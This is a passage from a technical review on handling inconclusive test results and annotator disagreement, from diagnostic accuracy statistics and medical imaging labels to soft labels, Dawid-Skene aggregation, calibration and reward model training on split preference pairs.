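(TP + FN + M₁) ln π + (FP + TN + M₀) ln(1 − π) + TP ln Se + FN ln(1 − Se) + TN ln Sp + FP ln(1 − Sp)

Here π is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. TP, FN, TN and FP count the true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives, and M₁ and M₀ count the diseased and healthy patients without a usable result. M₁ and M₀ appear only in the terms for π, so they don't directly affect the estimates of accuracy. To pool several studies, the model lets π, Se and Sp vary between studies and be correlated. For the 26 heart-scan studies, it gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 87.5%, close to the results of excluding the unusable scans.

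The two sides are partly estimating different things. If sensitivity means the share of all diseased patients who get a positive result, it is 85% in the worked example, and intention-to-diagnose estimates it without bias. It is biased as an estimate of how accurate the test would be if every patient got a clear result. A hospital deciding whether to offer the scan needs to know how often it will fail to give a clear result, but a patient who already has one needs to know how far to trust it, and intention-to-diagnose is misleading for that purpose. In the worked example, 5 of the 80 people with a negative result (6%) have the disease. Intention-to-diagnose counts ten more diseased people as negative, although none of them received a negative result, and this raises the figure to 15 of 90 (17%).

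The assumption that results are missing at random is also doubtful for heart scans. Pavlou and colleagues note that calcium deposits often make parts of an artery impossible to assess. If doctors also make more mistakes on calcified arteries they can barely read, the usable scans are the easier ones, and excluding the rest overstates accuracy. Ma and colleagues accept that the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict when their assumption fails.

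Intention-to-diagnose remains in use. Pavlou and colleagues recommend it to radiologists as a conservative approach, and *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later analysis of the same kind of scan, explicitly uses it as a worst-case scenario. Its results can go out of date as equipment improves. In another pooled analysis, *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, studies with older scanners included 48% of the patients but produced most of the non-diagnostic scans, which lowered the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. Publishing the full 3×2 table avoids choosing one rule for all readers.

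### What studies have to report

Under STARD, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results, missing responses and outliers. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews, published from 2005 to 2011, that checked whether studies followed the guideline. Of the 1,156 studies, 400 (35%) reported these results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers interpreted the rule differently.

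Reporting indeterminate results in full lets later researchers apply their own rule for handling them. Lutz, Hasan and colleagues (2023) reviewed antibody tests for measles in *Comparison of measles IgG enzyme immunoassays (EIA) versus plaque reduction neutralization test*. They first treated equivocal results as each original study had, then reclassified them as positive or negative, or excluded them, to check how far the conclusions depended on this choice.

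STARD-AI extends STARD to AI-based tests. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it keeps STARD's core principles and adds topics such as annotation procedures. The extension is useful because always giving an answer, as an AI system can, obscures inconclusive cases. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction* reviews systems that use ultrasound to judge whether the heart fills normally between beats. In one study, the standard guideline left 42.7% of patients indeterminate, while the AI models classified every patient. One model had an AUC of 0.84 among the patients the guideline could not classify. That is far better than guessing, but some of those classifications will be wrong, and a report that gives only the number of classified patients would not show the errors.

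### Lung nodules in the middle of the scale

The LIDC-IDRI dataset involves both inconclusive results and multiple raters. It contains 1,018 chest CT scans on which up to four radiologists marked nodules, small spots in the lung that may be cancer. They scored each nodule of at least 3 mm from 1 (very unlikely to be malignant) to 5 (highly suspicious). The radiologists first worked independently, then saw one another's anonymised annotations and could revise their own, but they did not have to agree.

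Researchers who train a model to separate benign from malignant nodules commonly drop those with middle scores. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) dropped the 612 of 2,557 nodules (24%) with a median score of 3. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2021) dropped the 949 of 2,505 (38%) with a mean score of 3. One would expect the median rule to remove more nodules, since scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2 have a median of 3 but a mean of 2.75. It probably removed fewer because the teams processed the data differently. Qin and colleagues note that counts vary between studies because of database updates, different software and different ways of combining the scores.

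Dropping the middle of the scale is not the same as dropping the items without a majority, as these examples show:

| Scores | Does one score have a majority? | Uncertain if the mean is 3 | Uncertain if the median is 3 | Unsure if the mean is 2.5 to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unsure |
| 3, 3, 3, 2 | Yes | Benign | Uncertain | Unsure |
| 4, 4, 4, 1 | Yes | Malignant | Malignant | Unsure |
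| 2, 2, 4, 4 | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unsure |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | No | Benign | Benign | Unsure |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | No | Benign | Benign | Benign |

When four radiologists all give a nodule a score of 3, the result is the closest equivalent of an inconclusive test, because every radiologist finds the nodule hard to judge. Scores of 2, 2, 4 and 4 show that the radiologists disagree. Both sets of scores have a mean of 3, so a user who sees only the mean cannot tell them apart.

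Disagreement between radiologists does not appear to be the main reason for a score in the middle. Qin and colleagues found that the scores different radiologists gave the same nodule differed by an average of 0.77 points for uncertain nodules, 0.78 for benign ones and 1.05 for malignant ones. Of the 949 uncertain nodules, 284 had a score from only one radiologist, so disagreement could not have produced their middle scores.

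The rule drops some kinds of nodules more often than others. In Qin and colleagues' data, it removes 42% of nodules up to 10 mm in diameter, but only 9% of those over 20 mm. It also removes 45% of part-solid nodules, compared with 34% of solid ones. The remaining nodules are easier to classify, and the two classes differ more clearly in size. This is the spectrum bias that Stahlmann and colleagues describe.

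Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.36% on the 1,945 nodules they kept. A 3×2 table can only provide limits for the accuracy on the full set, because nobody knows which of the 612 excluded nodules the radiologists would have called malignant if they had been forced to choose. The accuracy would be 72.5% if the model were wrong about all 612 and 96.5% if it were right about all of them.

*Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) excludes every score of 3, the indeterminate score, and keeps each radiologist's remaining score as a separate example. This removes a nodule that all four radiologists scored 3, but preserves their disagreement about a nodule scored 2, 2, 4 and 4, which enters the data as two low-risk and two high-risk examples. Narayanan warns that the exclusion should not be taken to improve clinical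 reliability, because doctors still have to deal with indeterminate nodules.

### Using the uncertain nodules

Some researchers keep the middle nodules as a third class. *Meta ordinal weighting net for improving lung nodule classification* (2021), *Meta Ordinal Regression Forest for Medical Image Classification with Ordinal Labels* (2022) and *AutoRad-Lung* (2025) all label a nodule "unsure" if its mean score is between 2.5 and 3.5. This class is wider than the group that other studies drop, so it includes some nodules that those studies would call benign or malignant.

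An "unsure" class may be easier to learn than the "complicated" class for sentence pairs, whose members had little in common except their votes. It falls naturally between benign and malignant, and models can use this order. Ordinal regression, for example, treats "unsure" as closer to "malignant" than "benign" is. But the uncertain nodules do not lie halfway between the other two classes in every respect. In the data of Qin and colleagues, their average diameter is 7.5 mm, compared with 7.0 mm for benign nodules and 14.5 mm for malignant ones. In texture they are more like the malignant nodules: 40% are part-solid, compared with 37% of malignant and 27% of benign nodules.

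Another method avoids classes and trains a model on the difference between two nodules' scores. *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews these attempts and raises a more basic objection, which also applies to nodules with clear scores. The scores are radiologists' opinions, which assume that every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker, and most have no laboratory diagnosis to confirm them. A model trained on them learns to imitate radiologists, whether or not they are right. The researchers therefore built a new dataset in which pathologists had confirmed each nodule's diagnosis. They still trained on the LIDC-IDRI scores, but as a separate task in which the model predicts the score itself, so a score of 3 no longer has to count as benign or malignant.

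### Uncertain labels without votes

The "uncertain" labels in CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, come from radiologists' reports rather than votes. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that reads the radiologist's report on each examination and labels 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. If the report says a pattern "may represent" fluid in the lungs, the program labels that finding uncertain. It does the same for "heart size is stable", which expresses no doubt but leaves unclear whether the heart is enlarged. An uncertain label therefore reflects the wording of one report, and another radiologist might have had no doubts about the same image.

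These labels are too common to overlook. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, 12.8% of the training examinations are uncertain and only 6.8% are positive. Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of using such labels:

- "Ignore" leaves the uncertain finding out of the training calculation but keeps the image for its other findings.
- "Zeros" counts uncertain findings as negative.
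- "Ones" counts them as positive.
- "Self-trained" first trains a model on the clear labels and then replaces each uncertain label with the probability that this model predicts.
- "Third class" trains the model to predict positive, negative or uncertain, and compares only the positive and negative probabilities when testing it.

The table gives the AUC for the five findings they tested, on 200 examinations that three radiologists had labelled from the images.

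| Method | Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Fluid in the lungs | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Ones | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-trained | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

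No method is best for every finding. The gap between the best and worst methods is statistically significant only for atelectasis and an enlarged heart, and many of the other differences in the table may therefore be noise.

The way radiologists write plausibly explains the significant differences. Irvin and colleagues suspect that "possible atelectasis" usually means the radiologist thinks it likely, which would explain why counting it as positive works well. Reports also often say "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program then marks both as uncertain. When radiologists reviewed such images, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. For the heart, many uncertain labels come from borderline descriptions such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", so ignoring these labels in training gives the model fewer difficult cases to learn from.

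The radiologists who labelled the test images could also express doubt, choosing between present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, and absent. The researchers then merged these into yes and no and took the majority of three votes. Merging the options hides differences between the raters, just as merging the retinal grades did.

Researchers still use the five methods, though not always in the same form. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes "ignore" as leaving out every record with any uncertain finding, which discards far more data than the original method. *Chest X-Rays Image Classification from beta-Variational Autoencoders Latent Features* (2021) uses label smoothing, which replaces an uncertain label with a random number from a range above 0.5. This trains the model to treat the finding as probably present, but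 less certain than a clear positive. Every uncertain label gets a number from the same range, so "possible atelectasis" and a passing mention of a stable heart count as equally strong evidence.

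## Estimating label probabilities from the votes

CheXpert had one report per examination, so the probability of an uncertain finding could only be guessed. A project with several votes per item can estimate a probability for each answer. Depending on the method, this is either the probability that the answer is correct or the share of people who would choose it. The two can differ a lot on an item without a majority.

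### Weighting annotators by their error rates

The best-known method for estimating which answer is correct comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it to measure how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model gives each annotator a table of error rates. For a question with three possible answers, the table has nine entries, such as the probability that the annotator answers B when the correct answer is C.

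If a project knows these tables, it can calculate the probability of each label from the votes:

P(label is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k) × θ_2(k) × θ_3(k)

Here π_k is how common label k is in the dataset, and θ_1(k) is the probability that annotator 1 would give the answer they gave if k were correct. The other two terms are the corresponding probabilities for annotators 2 and 3.

Suppose three annotators split 1-1-1. Annotator 1 is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Each annotator's mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong labels, and the three labels are equally common.

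| If the correct label is | Annotator 1 says A | Annotator 2 says B | Annotator 3 says C | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 75% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 12.5% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 12.5% |

The model assigns a probability of 0.75 to A, the reliable annotator's answer. If all three annotators had the same accuracy, each answer would have a probability of one third, so the method helps with a full split only when annotators differ in accuracy. It can also overrule a majority. If annotators 2 and 3 had both answered B, A would still have a probability of 0.64.

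In practice, the project has to estimate the tables from the same votes. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm does this by alternating between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* writes out in full:

1. Start with each item's vote shares as provisional label probabilities.
2. Estimate each annotator's table by comparing their answers with the provisional labels.
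3. Use the tables to recalculate the label probabilities, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Annotators' accuracy can be estimated from patterns of agreement across the whole dataset. In the example, annotator 1 would agree with each of the others on 56% of items, while annotators 2 and 3 would agree with each other on only 44%. The first round would put their accuracies at 71%, 67% and 67%, which would raise the probability of A in the split from 33% to 38%. With enough items, further rounds should bring the estimates close to 90% for annotator 1 and 60% for the other two.

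According to the documentation for Stan, a statistical modelling language, the same model works for diagnostic tests, with tests in place of annotators. The model can therefore estimate a test's accuracy without a reference standard, if its assumptions hold.

### When the assumptions fail

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has one correct label and that, given this label, annotators make mistakes independently. It also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for easy and hard items with the same label. A later model, GLAD, relaxes this last assumption by giving each item its own difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when several annotators label the same items and probably have different biases.

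Independence matters because the model counts two matching votes as two pieces of evidence. Suppose annotator 1 is right 75% of the time and answers A, while annotators 2 and 3 are right 65% of the time and both answer B. If their errors are independent, B has a probability of 66%. If annotator 3 always copies annotator 2, their votes should count only once, and A is more likely, at 56%. The algorithm would do even worse than this, because it would overestimate the accuracy of annotators 2 and 3 when they always agree.

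*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three language models as annotators. Two of them share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes, so assuming independence leads to the wrong label even with correct error rates for each model. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that extensions such as GLAD also assume independence.

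A real difference of view breaks the assumption of one correct label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, point out that models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators and not to ambiguous items. Suppose two annotators share the taste of most people on the project and two others do not. The algorithm might then rate the first two as 80% accurate and the others as 60% accurate. If the pairs split 2-2 on a yes/no question, the probability of the first pair's answer is

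(0.8² × 0.4²) / (0.8² × 0.4² + 0.2² × 0.6²) = 0.88

Although the votes are evenly split, the model gives one label a probability near 1 because the second pair of annotators are in the minority on other items. With the 3-3 splits on the Brexit tweets, it would have to treat either the immigrants or the control group as mistaken. The many-facet Rasch model has a related limitation, since it treats differences between raters as differences in severity. NUTMEG reduces the problem by estimating a separate label for each group.

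### Training on vote shares

Soft labels don't require anyone to be wrong. A project trains a model to predict each item's vote shares, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ p_k ln q_k

Here p_k is the share of votes for answer k, q_k is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all answers. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares.

During training, the adjustment to the model's score for each answer k depends on q_k − p_k, the target probability minus the predicted probability. Suppose a model predicts 70%, 20% and 10% for answers A, B and C on an item whose votes split 1-1-1. The differences are −0.37, +0.13 and +0.23, so training lowers the score for A and raises the other two until all three probabilities are one third. If the project had assigned A as the only label, training would keep pushing the probability of A towards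 100%.

A model trained on a label of 1/3-1/3-1/3 learns to predict that people will be evenly divided. The label doesn't show why the annotators disagreed, so three careless votes have the same effect on training as three firm opinions.

Chance splits do less harm than this suggests, because a model also learns from similar items. Suppose a dataset contains many similar items, each with three votes, on which 60% of people would answer A, 30% B and 10% C. The table shows the average label the model would train on.

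| Training labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares, all items | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Vote shares, without the 1-1-1 splits | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Majority labels, without the 1-1-1 splits | 73% | 24% | 3% |

Averaging the vote shares across items gives the correct label probabilities only if the project keeps the items without a majority. Dropping these items disproportionately removes votes for the rarest label, and using majority labels for the remaining items makes the distortion much worse.

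In an early experiment, *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2017) used 180 sentence pairs from SNLI with 1,000 votes each. Mixing soft labels from these votes into ordinary training improved accuracy under some conditions, and did better than adding 180,000 new pairs with one label each. The new pairs came from a different dataset, MNLI, so this was not a pure comparison between more votes and more items.

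Meissner and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in 2021 with AmbiNLI. They first trained BERT on the usual gold labels, then trained one version further on the vote shares of about 36,000 pairs with five votes each, and another on the gold labels of the same pairs. They tested both versions on pairs from ChaosNLI, which have 100 votes each.

| Test pairs | Measure | Gold labels | Vote shares |
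|---|---|---|---|
| From SNLI | Distance from human vote shares | 0.231 | 0.189 |
| From SNLI | Accuracy | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| From MNLI | Distance from human vote shares | 0.302 | 0.262 |
| From MNLI | Accuracy | 56.6% | 58.1% |

Training on vote shares brought the model closer to the human distribution and slightly improved its accuracy. AmbiNLI apparently left out pairs without a majority, so the experiment supports soft labels for contested items in general but doesn't test them on those pairs. Meissner and colleagues also expect that, for the same number of votes, labelling more pairs once would probably give higher accuracy than labelling fewer pairs several times.

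### Soft labels from three to five votes

With few votes, vote shares are often too extreme. Three matching votes give a soft label of 100%, although a fourth person might well disagree. One remedy is additive smoothing, which adds an imaginary vote for every answer before calculating the shares. For n_k votes out of N on a question with K answers, the label becomes

(n_k + 1) / (N + K)

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses this formula to evaluate classifiers, not to train them, on a yes/no question with three to six annotators per item. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes another option, which is to apply the softmax function to the vote counts. This makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to its number of votes, so answers without votes also get some probability.

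| Votes on three answers | Vote shares | One imaginary vote per answer | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-0-0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 67%, 17%, 17% | 91%, 5%, 5% |
| 2-1-0 | 67%, 33%, 0% | 50%, 33%, 17% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 1-1-1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 2-2-1 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 38%, 38%, 25% | 42%, 42%, 16% |

Neither method changes a 1-1-1 split, because both treat the answers equally and the votes are already even. A project could instead distribute the imaginary votes in proportion to how common each answer is in the dataset. If the overall shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, adding three imaginary votes in these proportions turns a 1-1-1 split into probabilities of about 42%, 32% and 27%.

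Smoothing also cannot show how much evidence is behind a label. The table below uses the same uniform prior as the earlier calculations.

| Votes | Soft label for each answer | 95% range for each answer's share in the population | Chance that some answer has a majority there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1 | 33% | 5% to 72% | 56% |
| 10-10-10 | 33% | 19% to 50% | 7.5% |
| 100-100-100 | 33% | 28% to 39% | Under 0.1% |

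All three items have the same soft label. With 300 votes, nearly all the uncertainty comes from real disagreement about the item. With three, much of it comes from the small sample, and more votes could reveal a clear majority. In one pair that Lalor and colleagues used, a welder fixes a beam in place. Of 1,000 annotators, 48.6% thought it followed that he was working on a building, and 50.1% thought this might or might not be true. Another thousand votes would probably leave this item close to evenly divided. Publishing the number of votes alongside the soft label lets users distinguish such items from those with too few votes.

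How many votes a project needs depends on what it wants the model to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on soft labels made from between 3 and 100 votes per ChaosNLI pair. Ten votes per pair gave 87% to 95% of the improvement in how closely the models' probabilities matched the share of human votes for each label. The models' ability to identify which pairs divide people stopped improving at about 20 to 50 votes per pair. These thresholds may differ for other tasks.

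Kohli also tested whether label smoothing could replace the extra votes, and found that it could not. Label smoothing moves the same amount of probability from the chosen label to all answers on every item, so a unanimous item and a contested one might both become 80%, 10% and 10%. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels from 100 votes, 0.49 with unsmoothed majority labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 with label smoothing at five different strengths.

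A project can also train on single votes, using a different one in each pass through the data. An item with a 1-1-1 split is then labelled A in one pass, B in another and C in a third. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that drawing a vote at random each time has the same expected loss as training on the soft label. The paper tests this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 votes each. With five votes per image, random single votes gave a cross-entropy of 0.560 against the full vote shares, compared with 0.586 for soft labels (lower is better). Each result is an average of only five runs, and there was no significant difference when training used all the votes.

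Asking annotators for probabilities is another way to get more information from few people. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes studies in which each annotator gave the most probable answer with its probability, the next most probable answer, and an answer they considered impossible. These responses could show whether a 1-1-1 split came from three unsure annotators or three confident ones.

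### Predicting each annotator's answer

A per-annotator model learns to predict how a particular person would label an item, so it uses who gave which answer, information that soft labels discard. A 1-1-1 split gives it three training examples that do not contradict one another, because each belongs to a different annotator.

One design processes the item with a shared network and has a separate output layer for each annotator. Another represents each annotator as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines it with a representation of the item to predict that annotator's answer. Annotators who answer similarly can get similar embeddings, so Xu and Jurgens consider the second design better suited to thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items.

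Adding up a model's predictions of how each annotator would vote gives a soft label. If three of a project's 50 annotators split 1-1-1 on an item, the model might predict that all 50 would have split 30-15-5. This can make up for having few votes, but only if the model predicts the missing votes well.

The approaches differ in what they need and what their probabilities mean:

| Approach | Needs annotator identities? | Data it needs | Meaning of a 60% probability |
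|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | Yes | Overlapping votes from the same annotators | The answer has a 60% chance of being correct |
| Soft labels | No | Several votes per item, or many similar items | 60% of people would choose the answer |
| Per-annotator model | Yes | Enough labels from each annotator | This annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the answer |

In their comparison, Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models use partial pooling, which estimates each annotator's behaviour partly from their own labels and partly from those of others. For example, suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on average, and a model gives this average the weight of ten labels. An annotator who got all of their first five labels right would have an estimated accuracy of 13/15, or 87%, instead of 100%. Partial pooling can improve both Dawid-Skene models and models that predict individual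 answers.

Xu and Jurgens also report that the field has moved from predicting a consensus label towards predicting the labels of individuals and groups, and the distribution of labels. They find mixed evidence on whether information about annotators' age, gender or background helps, and warn that a group's average does not reliably predict how an individual member will answer. Annotators' inconsistency also limits accuracy. The survey cites research on four language tasks in which people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time.

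### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements results

Fifteen teams took part in the latest Learning With Disagreements competition, which compared several of these approaches on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks, predicting the distribution of votes and predicting each annotator's answer.

Some items in the data have no majority. Four annotators rated whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same, on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. On another item, annotators split 2-2 over whether "I agree with what you said" follows from "yeah i can believe that". The published scores cover all items, so they do not separately measure how well the systems did on those without a majority.

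The table gives the errors in predicting individual answers. For irony and inference, the error is based on the share of wrong answers. For the two rating scales, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a percentage of the scale's length.

| Task | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Error of the best system | Error when always giving the most common answer |
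|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 872 | 37 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Same meaning, rated from −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Natural language inference | 4 | 483 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

The systems did best where the same four people had labelled nearly everything. But those annotators had also written explanations for their labels, and the leading systems used these explanations, so the gain may not hold for datasets that contain only votes. On the irony task, only the winning team did significantly better than the simple baseline at predicting individual answers, even though annotators had given an average of 186 labels each.

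The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. Those examples produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), used ten examples per annotator. The third-placed team trained a smaller model on text-annotator pairs and won both tasks on the inference data.

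All three teams produced their soft labels by predicting individual answers and adding them up. This is good evidence for per-annotator models when annotators' identities are available, but the systems also differed in other ways, so the competition does not isolate the effect of predicting individual answers. The distribution of votes remained difficult to predict. On irony, the best system's average error was equivalent to misestimating the share of people who saw irony by about 21 percentage points.

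Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether the systems can predict the answers of new people, which a developer would usually need them to do.

### Confidence adjusted to voted labels

A model that predicts the right answer can still be too confident about it. After training, developers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If two answers have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the labels of a separate set of items.

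If those labels come from a vote, an item that divides people 70-30 looks as certain as a unanimous one. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, illustrate the problem with an artificial dataset in which one group of items is split 70-30. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often its answer matches the label. Temperature scaling reduced the error against the voted labels from 3.3% to 1.1%. When they instead drew each test label at random according to the actual shares of opinion, the same adjustment raised the error from 6.3% to 9.6%. A developer who checked only the voted labels would have thought the model had improved.

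The researchers then compared three ways of choosing T on four datasets, using two models on each. The table gives the calibration error against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes.

| Dataset | Source of the votes | T fitted to voted labels | T fitted to vote shares | T fitted to one random vote per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | People | 4.3%, 4.5% | 1.5%, 0.9% | 1.5%, 0.8% |
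| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | People | 10.6%, 11.6% | 3.2%, 3.5% | 2.8%, 3.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin disease) | Synthetic | 18.7%, 17.0% | 9.8%, 7.1% | 10.1%, 7.5% |
| DermaMNIST (skin disease) | Synthetic | 22.3%, 24.7% | 5.1%, 3.3% | 5.1%, 3.3% |

Fitting the temperature T to the vote shares cut the error by roughly half or more in every case. A more flexible correction fitted to the shares cut the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting the same kind of flexible correction to voted labels helped little or not at all, so the main problem was the labels.

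When only voted labels are available, the researchers suggest softening them all by the model's average uncertainty about them. This reduced the error by between 9% and 77%. It worked least well for one of the skin-disease models, whose uncertainty was a poor guide to how much the annotators disagreed.

Tao and colleagues simulated the dermatologists' votes in the skin-disease datasets. They generated nine votes per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST from assumed rates of confusion between diagnoses, much like a Dawid-Skene error table. For example, each vote on an image labelled as melanoma had a 73% chance of being for melanoma, whether the case was textbook or borderline. The size of the errors depends on these assumed rates, and the experiment cannot show how well the method handles images that divide real doctors. The photographs and sentence pairs have human votes and support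 the same general conclusion.

One random vote per item was enough because the developer estimates only a single number, T, from thousands of votes, so chance differences largely cancel out. Temperature scaling uses T to correct the model's general level of confidence. One vote cannot show whether a particular item is contested, and Kohli's models needed 20 to 50 votes per item to learn which items divided people.

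Tao and colleagues call a label drawn at random from the annotators' votes the "true label", but a model can match the votes and still be wrong. On questions of taste, there may be nothing to predict except the votes. But a biopsy can often settle the diagnosis of a skin lesion, and a patient needs to know the probability of cancer more than the share of dermatologists who would suspect it. If only 40% of specialists notice a faint lesion in a retinal image, a model calibrated to their votes should output 40% even when the lesion is certainly there.

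## Training a reward model on split preference pairs

Suppose four annotators compare two responses, and two prefer A and two prefer B. To train a reward model on this pair, a developer has to turn the votes into a target q, the probability that A is the better response. For two responses, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d))

Here d is the score of A minus the score of B, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred. The gradient of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − q.

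Training moves d in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a negative gradient increases A's lead and a positive one reduces it. If the model currently scores A one point higher than B, σ(d) is 0.731, and the developer's options have these effects:

| Treatment of the 2-2 split | Target q | Gradient at d = 1 | Where this pair alone would take the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label it A | 1 | −0.269 | A's lead keeps growing |
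| Label it B | 0 | +0.731 | B overtakes A, and its lead keeps growing |
| Soft label | 0.5 | +0.231 | Equal scores |
| Toss a coin | 1 or 0 | +0.231 on average | Depends on the toss |
| Discard it | None | 0 | No change |

Label B has nearly three times the effect of label A because it contradicts the model's current ranking. A soft label of 0.5 trains the model to give both responses equal scores. If the pair is discarded, their scores depend only on what the model has learned from other pairs.

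Choosing the winner of a split pair by coin toss matches the soft label only on average. If the developer tosses once and keeps the result, every pass through the data pushes the scores in the same direction, and the model may memorise an arbitrary winner. A fixed rule can do more harm. If the longer response wins every split pair, for example, the model will learn to reward length.

The developer can also enter the four votes as four separate examples. Their gradients add up to 2 × (−0.269) + 2 × 0.731 = 0.924, which is four times the gradient of the soft label. The scores still move towards equality, but the pair has four times the weight.

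### From one pair to many

A reward model also generalises from similar pairs. Suppose a dataset has many pairs in which response A is detailed and response B is brief, 60% of people prefer A, and each pair gets four votes. About 35% of the pairs will split 2-2, 48% will have a majority for A and 18% a majority for B. The model learns a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between A and B, where p is the average target for A.

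| Training labels | Average target for A | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares, all pairs | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| Majority labels, with 0.5 or a coin toss for 2-2 splits | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Vote shares, without the 2-2 splits | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Majority labels, without the 2-2 splits | 72.6% | 0.98 |

All four methods rank A above B, but using majority labels and dropping the splits more than doubles the gap in reward. The gap matters because the chatbot's training weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(d/β), where d is the gap and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, and a gap of 0.98 multiplies them by about 17,000. Real training does not reach this ideal exactly, but an exaggerated gap still pushes the chatbot harder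 towards one style.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves. It uses the same loss, but with

d = β [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

π(A) is the probability that the chatbot in training produces response A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the original model does. A response therefore has a high score if training has made it more likely.

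The developer still has to choose q, so the table of gradients also applies to DPO, with an extra factor of β when the gradient reaches the chatbot's log-probabilities. A soft label of 0.5 has a slightly different meaning in DPO, because pushing d towards zero preserves the original model's ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. If the original model was four times as likely to write A as B, the soft label teaches the chatbot to keep that ratio rather than make them equally likely.

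### Models with a third outcome

Rao and Kupper proposed an extension of the Bradley-Terry model for tie votes in 1967, which Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply to reward models:

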